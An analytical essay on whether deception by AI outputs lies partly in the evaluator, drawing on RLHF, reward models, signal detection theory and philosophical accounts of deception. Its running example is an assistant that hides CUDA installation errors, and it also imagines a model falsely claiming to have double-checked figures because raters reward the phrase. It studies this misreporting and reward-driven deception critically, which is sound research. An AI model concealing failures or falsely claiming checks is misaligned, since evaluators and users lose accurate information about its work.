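# Locating failures in the evaluator rather than the generator when AI outputs deceive

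## Generator, evaluator and evidence: the terms of the question

AI systems sometimes produce outputs that leave people with false beliefs. A chatbot may agree with a user's mistake, or a coding assistant may report that a job is finished when it isn't. The model produced the output, but somebody also accepted it based on the evidence they had, and developers use people's verdicts on outputs to train models. On one view, the deception is therefore partly a property of whoever judges the output.

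Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe a deliberately simple case in which a person asks an AI assistant to install an Nvidia graphics card driver and CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on the card. The driver installs, but CUDA doesn't. The assistant had added `2>/dev/null` to its command, which discards error messages, so the log the person reads covers the driver and contains nothing about CUDA. The person compares this log with one from another attempt, in which CUDA also failed to install but the error message is visible. The person prefers the clean log because it looks like better work.

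Where does the failure lie? There are three candidates.

One candidate is the *generator*, the AI model whose output someone judges. The assistant issued the command that discarded the errors, and if it had left them alone, it would have misled nobody. Another is the *evaluator*, whoever or whatever judges the output. A successful installation would have printed a message, so the lack of one meant that the assistant had either skipped CUDA or tried, failed and hidden the error. The person could not tell which and gave the assistant the benefit of the doubt, although running the installation again with error messages on would have exposed the failure. The last candidate is the *evidence pipeline*, which is everything that decides what the evaluator sees, including sources, logs, tools, the time available and the order of presentation. This log recorded only what the commands printed, not the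 state of the machine afterwards. If a script had tried to run a small CUDA program after each installation and logged the result, the same person would have reached a different verdict on the same assistant.

Any of these changes would have been enough, so "where does the failure lie?" can have several correct answers. The question concerns causes and repairs, which are separate from blame. If someone skims a log, changing how they read it may be an excellent repair even if they are not to blame.

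Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly sort the weaknesses of a common training method into problems with the human feedback, the model that imitates this feedback, and the AI system that developers train using that model. Within human feedback, they separate errors people make because of limited time, attention or care from errors they make because they never saw the necessary information. They concede that the line is blurry, because a person who has all the information but no time to read it is effectively missing some of it. For example, an evaluator may have a full log but no time to reach the error on line 6,000. It seems sensible to count time as part of the evidence pipeline, since whoever organises the work usually sets the time limit, and the evaluator has to work within it.

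"Evaluator" is a deliberately broad term. The definition of deception in *AI Deception* (2025) allows the receiver of a misleading signal to be a human, an evaluation system or another AI agent. The CUDA case is not unusual. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, has a category for reports that omit a material fact the model already knew. The CUDA log belongs in that category only if the assistant ever registered the failure, which can't be determined from the log.

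### How judgements become training

The evaluator's mistake matters more because it can spread beyond one computer through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train a model to produce outputs which people, or a model of people's preferences, score highly. Lambert (2025) describes the basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences between its outputs, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

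In the preference step, a person usually sees two outputs for the same request and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

The second model is the *reward model*. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an output into a single number, the reward r. The standard link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry rule:

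P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the rule predicts an even split. If A's reward is 0.5 higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 62% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a reward on its own doesn't show whether an output is any good. When people compare two failed installations, one still wins, and the reward model still learns from the result.

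Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen output. Suppose A's reward is currently 0.5 higher than B's. If the person chose A, the penalty is about 0.47. If the person chose B, it is about 0.97, and the adjustment narrows the gap and eventually reverses it. The rule treats individual choices as noisy, so occasional slips by different people tend to average out over many comparisons, but a mistake that most people share does not. If 62% of them prefer the log with the hidden error, the best-fitting reward for that log is 0.5 higher than for the other.

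In the last step the original model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original. A large β makes drifting cheap, and training then pushes harder towards whatever scores well. Shapira and colleagues call this strength optimisation pressure. It also exists without any further training: a developer can draw N outputs, score them all and deliver only the top one, and a larger N means more pressure.

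This kind of training uses a score, the *proxy reward*, in place of the actual quality of the output, the *true reward*. Casper and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward model learning from approval, which leaves a difference between what is good and what people rate as good. A model can exploit that difference during training.

The gap between true and proxy reward can be split into modelling error and judging error. Modelling error arises because the reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, and judging error arises because those choices don't track the quality of the work. Collecting more comparisons reduces modelling error, but it doesn't reduce judging error if the same kind of person reads the same kind of log. For example, a reward model that perfectly imitated the person in the CUDA case would always give the hidden error the higher reward.

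RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Lambert describes a newer one, used for mathematics, code and other tasks, in which a program checks the answer instead of people giving preferences. The program is then the evaluator, and it too can pass bad work if it tests for the wrong thing.

### Raters and users

A *rater* is someone a company pays to compare or score outputs so that a model can learn from the judgements. A *user* is someone who relies on the output for their own purposes. According to Lambert, the preference data behind the most popular language models comes from professional workforces that follow detailed written instructions about what counts as a better output.

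Raters and users differ in ways that affect where errors come from. A rater usually has no stake in whether CUDA works. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay raters per example, which gives raters a reason to cut corners. A user has good reason to care and will probably discover the missing toolkit within the hour, though perhaps after approving the work. But the user may have gone to the assistant because they lacked the knowledge needed to check its work.

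A user who mistakenly approves an output makes a bad decision, while a rater's mistaken approval goes into the reward model and can affect what the trained model does for everyone.

The roles overlap. Many applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a user who clicks one is rating the output. Lambert writes that some applications use these clicks for training and others only to compare models. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose users could rate an answer without having seen the web pages the model had read to write it, and whose privacy policy allowed OpenAI to train on that feedback. AI systems now also supply some of the feedback that once came only from people. An AI judge can read long logs that would bore a person, but like any evaluator it depends on what the pipeline delivers to it.

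### Telling false from true, and merely being suspicious

If evaluators are part of the problem, it is useful to measure how good they are. The share of errors they catch is a poor measure, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that accuracy depends both on how well a person can tell two states of the world apart and on how cautiously the person sets the bar for responding. The theory, which grew out of work on radar and later spread to psychology, measures the two separately.

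Take a set of reports, some true and some false, and an evaluator who either flags a report as false or lets it pass. Let H be the share of false reports that the evaluator flags (hits) and FA the share of true reports that the evaluator also flags (false alarms). The formulas, in the form that Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use, are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

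c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 30% becomes about −0.52. The measure d′ ("d-prime") captures *discrimination*, the ability to tell true from false, and is zero for someone who flags both at the same rate. The measure c captures *response bias*, a tendency to call things false, or to call them true, whether or not they are. When flagging is the response, a negative c means a tendency to flag.

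An even-handed evaluator might flag 70% of the false reports and 30% of the true ones, while a suspicious evaluator might flag 80% of the false reports and 42% of the true ones.

| | Even-handed | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| False reports flagged | 70% | 80% |
| True reports flagged | 30% | 42% |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| c | 0 | −0.32 |
| Correct verdicts in 100, if 50 are false | 70 | 69 |
| Correct verdicts in 100, if 10 are false | 70 | about 60 |

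On a test made up only of false reports, the suspicious evaluator scores ten points higher. The two evaluators have nearly identical values of d′, though, so the suspicious one is more willing to flag reports but no more skilled at telling false from true. When only 10 reports in 100 are false, the suspicious evaluator catches one more of them (8 instead of 7) and wrongly flags about 11 more of the true ones (38 instead of 27). That can still be worthwhile if a missed failure would do serious harm. A more skilled evaluator, who caught 80% of false reports while flagging only 30% of true ones, would have a d′ of about 1.37.

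The sign of c depends on what one counts as a hit. Hubeny and colleagues study news headlines and count a true headline judged true as a hit, so in their coding a positive c means a tendency to reject. The suspicious evaluator would score +0.32 on their scale, with the same d′. They also allow the bar to differ between kinds of item. They measure "myside bias" as the difference between a person's c for headlines that suit their politics and their c for headlines that don't. Likewise, a person checking logs might readily accept tidy ones and scrutinize messy ones, and a single overall c would hide both habits by averaging them.

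The value of d′ depends on both the evaluator and the evidence, though it is easily misread as a fixed trait of the person. If a sound piece of work and a botched one leave identical logs, nobody who sees only the logs can tell them apart, so d′ for that pair is zero for experts and novices alike. They can only become more or less suspicious of both pieces of work.

### What "partly" means

The claim at issue is that deception by AI outputs is partly a property of the evaluator, because the same output may mislead one evaluator and not another. In the CUDA example, someone who skims the log for red text finds none and approves. Someone who knows that a successful installation prints a confirmation message notices that the message is missing. A script that tries to run a CUDA program doesn't use the log, so the log can't mislead it.

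The word "partly" also means that the generator still matters. The person who gave the clean log too much credit understood the other log correctly, and the assistant's command accounted for the difference. The assistant may not intend to deceive anyone, however. Some researchers use the term "functional deception" for behaviour that exists because it misleads, whether or not anyone intends it. If that notion holds up, a generator could learn such behaviour simply because evaluators kept approving the results.

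The argument for the claim is that the shortcuts people take and the information they lack affect the reward model, which in turn affects how the trained system behaves. How useful the claim is in practice depends on how three remedies compare: training evaluators, changing the evidence they see, and constraining the model itself.

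## The argument that deception lies partly in the receiver

Whether the assistant in the CUDA case deceived anyone depends on the definition of deception, and there is no agreed one. On the traditional philosophical account, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. By that standard, the assistant deceived its user only if it meant to, which can't be determined from the log. Someone must believe the falsehood for deception to occur, but the deceiver's intention is what distinguishes it from an honest mistake.

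Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that defining deception as intentionally causing a false belief is too narrow even for people and animals. Fireflies and butterflies mislead predators and prey without having intentions about what other animals believe. A signal can also mislead without producing an outright belief. A big poker bet may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can raise enough doubt to make the opponent fold.

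Functional accounts drop the intention and ask what the signal does for its sender. The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki gave one in 2005, and Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, carried it over to AI systems that act by producing text. On their version a signal is deceptive when all of these hold:

- a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller, and Y may be the withholding of a signal;
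- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller;
- the response would be appropriate if Y meant X;
- X is not the case.

In the CUDA case, Y is a log with no error in it, X is "everything installed", and the response is the person's preference for that log. Kenton and colleagues added the clause about withholding. Searcy and Nowicki had left it out because animals that fight or court each other don't usually owe each other information. People do expect an AI assistant to cooperate, however, and without the clause it would be hard to count discarding an error message as deceptive.

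"Benefit" is an odd word to apply to a language model. Kenton and colleagues suggest reading it as lower loss or higher reward in training, which at least makes it measurable. They prefer the functional view because nobody can reliably ascribe intent to existing AI systems, and perhaps nobody will be able to for future ones. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, likewise classifies deceptive behaviours without referring to mental states or moral intent.

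This places much of the deception outside the signaller. The receiver has to register something and respond to it, and under RLHF the signaller's benefit also depends on receivers' judgments, because the reward model learned from them what to score highly. A firefly that lures prey gets a meal regardless of what the prey thinks of it, whereas a model's reward depends on the judgments of the people it misleads.

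Some definitions of deception leave out the real receiver. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model and would serve the model's instructions if a "credulous, rational recipient" acted on it. The verdict on a model therefore doesn't depend on who reads the output, which suits a test of models. But such a test can't show how much the reader matters, because the definition has already fixed the reader.

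### Misleading by accident, and otherwise

Models can mislead people by accident for many reasons, including out-of-date training data and simple error. Fallis and Lewis therefore require any analysis of deception to have a non-arbitrary way to separate deceptive signals from accidentally misleading ones. The traditional account uses the sender's intention to separate them, while functional accounts use the sender's benefit. If a sender gains by misleading, some mechanism, such as natural selection, reinforces the misleading signal, which explains why the sender keeps producing it.

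Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, think benefit is the wrong test for deception. Some white lies leave the liar worse off and help the person who hears them, but they are still lies. Artiga and Paternotte propose function instead, meaning the effect that explains why a trait exists. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On this account, something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone or keeping information from them, and it succeeds. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms its group but doesn't deceive it, since alarm calls exist because of the times they were accurate.

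Artiga and Paternotte's firefly example shows how much a deceptive signal can depend on the receiver. Fireflies called *Photuris* flash in the pattern that females of another kind, *Photinus*, use as a mating signal. *Photinus* males fly towards the flash and the *Photuris* eats them. Selection favoured the *Photuris* that lured more prey, so their flash matches the pattern that *Photinus* males approach. If the males had approached a different rhythm, selection would have favoured that one. The males are not foolish to approach the flash, because that is how they find mates. A male that ignored every such flash would be safe from *Photuris* but leave no offspring.

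Training can work like natural selection. A model might sometimes end a report with "I double-checked these figures" when it checked nothing. If raters like the sentence and choose the reports that contain it, the reward model learns to score it highly, and further training makes it common. Its misleading effect is then no accident, even if no rater, developer or part of the model planned it. The raters' weakness also determines the form the deception takes. If footnotes had impressed them and claims of checking had not, the model would have learned to add footnotes.

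The difficulty with the capuchin applies here too. If the sentence was true nine times in ten during training, and the reports that contained it really were better, then raters had good reason to reward it, and a later false use looks more like a mistaken alarm call than a firefly's lure. A high rate of false claims isn't enough to tell these apart. A researcher would need to look separately at the cases where no check had taken place, and find out whether the sentence still won comparisons there and whether training made it more frequent.

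The two functional accounts can disagree about such a sentence. Kenton and colleagues count a false use as deceptive if it earns reward, whereas for Artiga and Paternotte it depends on which uses explain the habit. Artiga and Paternotte's account also works better for a model that has finished training and no longer receives reward, because it is based on why the behaviour exists. Kenton and colleagues' benefit test has to use the reward that the output would have earned.

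### Fair signalling that counts as deceptive

Functional accounts also have the opposite problem, because they can classify signals that seem fair as deceptive. The standard example is a game from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which Fallis and Lewis retell with an imaginary species. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability, and the male doesn't know which. She sends a signal and he picks a place to mate. Each cell below lists her payoff first and his second.

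| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

For Skyrms, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It deceives if the sender uses it systematically and gains at the receiver's expense, compared with what each would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one example, terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. A male who gets the shared signal does best to choose the beach. If the female is amphibious, the signal has raised the probability of "terrestrial" from 1/3 to 1/2, and her payoff is 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew the truth, while his is 8 instead of 10. Skyrms calls this deception, but Fallis and Lewis think his test for misleading is too broad. The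 example shows why, since the signal amounts to "I am terrestrial or amphibious", which is true, and it also raises the probability of the right answer.

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, uses the same game to raise a problem that remains even under a stricter test for misleading. The paper treats sender and receiver as joint managers of a channel that turns states of the world into acts. The arrangement just described is the best available for females, who average 10 while males average about 8.7. The best one for males gives them 10 and females about 4.7. A compromise halfway between the two gives females 7.3 and males 9.3, and no other arrangement makes one side better off than this without making the other worse off.

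One version of this compromise uses a separate signal for each place. Terrestrial females send 70% of the beach signals and amphibious females send 30%, so a male who receives one should put the chance of "amphibious" at 30%, slightly below the 33% he started with. When an amphibious female sends the signal, it moves him away from the truth, and she gains 8 points while he loses 2, which makes it deceptive by Skyrms's test. Martínez also tried three of the stricter measures that Fallis and Lewis had proposed for consideration, and all three count the signal as misleading. Yet a neutral designer could have chosen this scheme to be fair to both animals.

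Martínez accepts that misleading the receiver to the sender's benefit is an important part of deception, but objects to inferring manipulation from individual signals. The receiver also has leverage. In the beach example, the receiver can refuse to go, and the arrangement that suits the receiver best is the mirror image of the one that suits the sender best.

Something similar could be true of a chatbot that simplifies. A hurried user who gets short answers and rates them highly will sometimes be wrong about a detail, but may still prefer this to reading three pages of qualifications every time. Even discarding error messages could be reasonable if nearly all of them were harmless warnings and the user wanted short logs, though not if it hid failed installations. So calling a single output "functionally deceptive" doesn't establish that anybody was exploited. That requires looking at the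 whole pattern of outputs and responses, which depends on both the generator and the evaluator.

### Banal deception

In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale argues that deception depends mainly on the user's perception. He uses the term "banal deception" for misleading effects that are part of how a technology ordinarily works. In film, an older example, viewers see still pictures as movement because of how human vision works, and engineers built cinema around that fact. Voice assistants similarly rely on people's habit of hearing a person behind a voice.

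Natale lists five characteristics of banal deception. It is ordinary, it has some value for the user, and users take it for granted without thinking of it as deception. It is also "low definition", meaning that the technology leaves gaps for the user to fill. Siri, for example, has a name and a voice, and people supply the personality. Finally, designers build it in, using what they know about how people react, so it is not an accident in Fallis and Lewis's sense. In *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (2024), Natale extends the idea to ChatGPT, whose answers appear word by word as if someone were typing them. He also argues that research on deception has focused on the deceiver and neglected the deceived, who play an active part.

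Natale's concept of deception is very wide. Much of what Natale describes involves no false belief about anything that matters. A cinema audience, for example, doesn't go home believing that the pictures moved. Natale anticipates the objection that this makes deception no different from normal perception, and replies that there is a spectrum with fraud at one end. The idea of gaps is probably the useful part for judging AI outputs. A coding assistant that writes only "Done" leaves a gap that the reader can fill by assuming somebody tested the result.

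Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) argue in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* that chatbots lack the cognitive equipment to deceive deliberately, but that their output is still deceptive because of users' biases and the setting in which people read it. The argument for the receiver's role doesn't need such a strong claim about the models, since a model could be fully capable of deliberate deception and still depend on a reader's habits to succeed. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues that when AI systems give deceptive explanations for their decisions, the causes include technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities as well as malice.

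Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, describe deception by chatbots as "co-produced" by the model's training and the user's projection. As evidence, they report that Zhan and colleagues found chatbots exploiting people's default assumption that what they hear is true. Zhan and colleagues asked 220 people in Britain and the United States which kinds of deceptive answer they had met from ChatGPT, and 54% mentioned oversimplified ones. The survey doesn't support the claim about a default to truth, because that default was part of the theory the researchers started from and they didn't test it. They also recruited only people who said they had already come across deceptive answers. If Natale is right that users mostly don't notice banal deception, a survey of people who noticed will miss most of it. Better evidence has to come from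 experiments that vary the cues in a text and measure what people believe.

### The argument and the swap test

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. An output deceives only if it leaves some evaluator with a false belief, or without a true one, and does so by more than accident.
2. Whether a given output has that effect depends on how the evaluator reads it, as well as on what it contains and what other evidence arrives with it.
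3. When developers train a model on evaluators' verdicts, outputs that win approval become more common. If approval came from a mistake, the mistake helps to explain both why the misleading output is common and what form it takes.
4. So both the single act of deception and the habit behind it depend partly on properties of evaluators.

Someone who thinks deception requires intent will want to add intent to the opening premise, but this doesn't remove the evaluator, because a deliberate liar also needs someone to believe the lie. Someone who defines deception by whether an imaginary credulous reader would be fooled disagrees with the premise itself, since that definition doesn't require any actual person to believe anything. The premise about training is empirical and could turn out to be weak for a particular model or behaviour.

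The premise about reading can be tested by swapping the evaluator and then the generator. The tester first changes the evaluator while holding the output and the rest of the evidence fixed. If the false belief goes away, the evaluator made a difference. The tester then restores the original evaluator and changes the generator. In the CUDA case, either swap prevents the false belief. A reader who expects a confirmation message rejects the clean log, and the original reader was not fooled by the log that showed the error. Researchers do the second swap on a larger scale when they run different models through the same tests.

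The claim that deception lies partly in the receiver isn't trivial, because replacing the evaluator doesn't always help. If successful and failed installations leave identical logs, a different evaluator reading those logs would do no better, and the fault lies with the generator and the evidence pipeline.

Tracing deception partly to the receiver is useful because evaluators differ, and some of them can learn. A sceptic might object that the argument proves too much, since arsenic kills partly because of how human bodies work, yet nobody concludes that poisoning lies partly in the victim. In a causal sense it does, but the observation is useless because people hardly differ in their metabolism and can't change it. AI deception also differs from poisoning because a model trained on verdicts gets some of its habits from the people who judged it, whereas earlier victims had no effect on arsenic's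 chemistry.

In general, the question of what fraction of the deception lies in the evaluator has no answer. The following invented figures show how many of 100 failed installations the evaluator wrongly approves.

| | Evaluator skims for errors | Evaluator looks for the confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant hides errors | 80 | 20 |
| Assistant shows errors | 10 | 5 |

Making both changes cuts wrongful approvals from 80 to 5, which prevents 75. Changing the evaluator alone prevents 60 and changing the assistant alone prevents 70. These add up to 130 rather than 75 because either change prevents many of the same failures. Counting the changes in sequence makes the total correct, but each change's share then depends on the order. The evaluator gets credit for 60 of the 75 (80%) if it changes first, but only 5 (about 7%) if the assistant does.

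One possible rule is to average over the possible orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. This credits the evaluator with 32.5 and the assistant with 42.5. But nothing about the installations requires that rule, and comparing the skimmer with an even better evaluator would change the figures again. People can decide what to repair without these shares if they know what each change would achieve with everything else left as it is, and what it would cost.

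### Does this blame the deceived?

The obvious moral objection to this argument is that it blames people for being fooled, and some of the literature is open to that objection. Natale writes in *Deceitful Media* that responsibility for the outcome of an interaction "is shared between the technology and the human". Narwane and colleagues concede that implying users are complicit may seem harsh, but hope that recognising their part will help users take back control and "assert individual responsibility".

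Narwane and colleagues also discuss a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The parents contend that ChatGPT had become his main companion and deepened his emotional dependence on it. The researchers raise the possibility that users become active participants in their own deception, and note that children are less able to protect themselves. Calling a child in that position a co-producer of the deception would be grotesque if it meant he shared the blame.

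Locating deception partly in the receiver needn't mean blaming the receiver. A cause is something whose absence would have changed the outcome, while responsibility also depends on things like what someone knew, what they could have done and what they owed to others. When a swindler targets confused elderly people, their confusion is one cause of the fraud, but most people blame the swindler more for exploiting it.

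Respondents to Zhan and colleagues' survey, who had received misleading outputs themselves, seem to have distinguished between failing to catch a false answer and being responsible for it. Only 9% said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, so most had presumably passed up a chance to catch a false one. When asked who was responsible for misleading outputs, 50% named the designers, 21% named ChatGPT itself and 10% named users. These answers show how users assign responsibility, though they don't settle who is morally responsible.

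Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies where the objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The definition of the offence thus includes a weakness in the receiver, but the prohibition falls entirely on those who supply or use the system. Because the ban covers effects as well as objectives, it can apply, like a functional account of deception, without proof that anyone intended the distortion.

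The EU amended the Act in July 2026, adding two prohibitions to Article 5. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The amendments rolled back nothing already in force, according to the explainer *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, so the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities stands.

Separating cause from blame answers only part of the objection. Some evaluators do have duties. A company that pays people to rate outputs, sets their time limits and trains a model on the results is responsible for how well they judge, in a way that a member of the public is not. A remedy can also burden people without blaming them. If everyone must learn to check chatbot outputs for misleading claims, users take on work that developers would otherwise have to pay for. Article 5 gives users limited help, because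 the only vulnerabilities it lists are age, disability and social or economic situation. An engineer who skims a tidy log at the end of a long shift has a weakness that a model can learn to exploit, but that weakness falls under none of these.

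## The shortcuts people use to judge AI text

An engineer who approves a tidy log without testing the result is using a *heuristic*, a quick rule of judgement that relies on an easy cue instead of a check. People keep such rules because they usually work. But they learned these rules from human writing, and AI text can have the same cues without the knowledge, effort or honesty that used to produce them.

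Misjudging who wrote a text is a separate mistake from misjudging whether it is true, since an AI system can write an accurate news report. Much of the research covers only mistakes about authorship, which matter for news, reviews and dating profiles because readers may not know that a machine was involved. Raters and chatbot users already know that an AI produced the output, so their mistakes concern its truth or quality.

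### The presumption of honesty

People mostly believe what others tell them. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume honesty because deception doesn't cross their minds or because they see too little evidence of it, and they stop presuming it only in certain situations. Truth bias is the related tendency to take a message as honest whether or not it is.

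Believing every report can be a good policy when most reports are true. The even-handed evaluator in the signal detection example is right 70% of the time, whatever the mix of true and false reports. If 95% of reports are true, someone who believes them all is right 95% of the time. Believing everything works better than even-handed evaluation whenever more than 70% of reports are true. But as Levine points out, it leaves people vulnerable to occasional deceit, because they accept every false report.

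A person who lies usually has a reason, and a listener who knows it can be on guard. A chatbot can give a false answer without any such reason and in the same manner as a true one, so the user may have no cause for suspicion. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, 54% of people who had caught ChatGPT misleading them carried on using it, 39% cut back and 7% stopped. Half had met misleading answers while doing research. Carrying on may be sensible if most answers are right, and 44% said they occasionally checked answers.

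*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) found that South Africans were better than other participants at recognising true news stories about South Africa, but worse at spotting fake ones written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both differences came from their higher level of trust. In signal detection theory, this looks like a difference in response bias rather than discrimination.

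### Human-sounding style

When only people wrote, a warm tone and stories about family were reliable signs of a human author. Language models learn from human writing and reproduce both.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 participants. They collected real profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and people on a dating site, and trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models, to write similar ones. In the three main experiments, participants read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-written, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 50–52% of the time, which is close to chance.

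Participants agreed with each other slightly more than chance would produce, so they must have shared some cues that didn't work. To find these cues, the researchers compared the features that predicted people's verdicts with those that predicted a profile's actual origin.

| Feature of the profile | Participants took it as a sign of | Actually pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI |
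| Grammatical problems | AI | Human |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | Human |
| Contractions | Human | AI |
| First-person pronouns | Human | Neither |
| Family topics | Human | Neither |

The profiles contained usable evidence. A separate group of 1,300 crowdworkers marked which profiles seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without being asked who wrote them. A simple rule based on these marks identified the source 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants who tried to judge it directly. Those participants had also used the useful cues, but their reliance on misleading cues cancelled out the benefit.

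The other three experiments tested whether a generator could take advantage of this. The researchers produced a large number of AI profiles, predicted which ones people would take for human, and kept the top fifth. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by humans and 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles. Weak optimisation pressure and rough predictions of readers' judgments were enough to produce this effect. The models got no further training, the selection was about as strict as choosing the best of five drafts, and the predictions had matched people's verdicts only about 58% of the time on the earlier data.

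The results with newer models are mixed. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge magazine and newspaper articles, half of them written by AI. On a first batch of 60 articles, the four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. They rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often used AI for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%, a d′ of about 3.2.

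Those five then judged articles from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro as well as GPT-4o, including some reworded to hide their origin. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure. The inexperienced judges treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a human writer, although the human articles had more errors.

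AI-written news seems to fool most readers. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 participants to rate news items on separate scales for source and authenticity. The machine-written items came from six models, including GPT-4o and some much smaller ones. The study found no reliable difference between the source ratings for human and machine text. Despite the large sample, this evidence is limited because only about 2% of the items were human-written. The reported totals are also inconsistent. If 1,054 people had each judged at least five items, they would have made more than 5,000 judgements, but the study reports 2,318.

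Text still contains evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote it, even when readers miss it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best AI models now match specialised detectors at telling AI writing from human writing, and that across 61 models this ability correlates closely with general capability. An AI judge could therefore tell whether AI wrote a text when most people can't, though this wouldn't establish whether the text is true.

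### Fluency

A clear, well-organised explanation used to suggest that the writer understood the subject, or had at least put effort into it, but language models write fluently even about things they get wrong.

Direct evidence that fluency misleads people about AI text is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, an earlier and smaller report, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) describe a "fluency trap" in which GPT-4's text passes for human because it reads so well. But they didn't measure fluency, and the advantage they found for GPT-4 doesn't appear in their larger study.

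In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in AI outputs and a different group score overall quality. Fluency errors appeared in only about 1% of outputs and had no detectable effect on the scores. If nearly every output is fluent, fluency can't help an evaluator choose between two of them. It may still make people trust all of them too much, but comparing fluent outputs with each other can't reveal that.

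The same researchers also asked models to write in complex or simple language. Complex outputs tended to get higher quality scores, but complexity barely changed how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

### Confident wording

People who know a subject tend to speak confidently about it, and those who bluff risk embarrassment. A model's tone, however, can depend on a single line of instructions. To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions telling models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check. The researchers then checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

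| Style of answer | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are rough because they come from only about 60 outputs per style (300 across five styles), and the researchers knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The study concerns whether answers were true, and the crowdworkers were doing much the same job as raters.

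Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found the same effect of tone on people who only read the answers. Across their experiments, 301 participants read answers to exam or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. They gave higher estimates when an answer began "I am sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure", and lower estimates still when it began "I am not sure".

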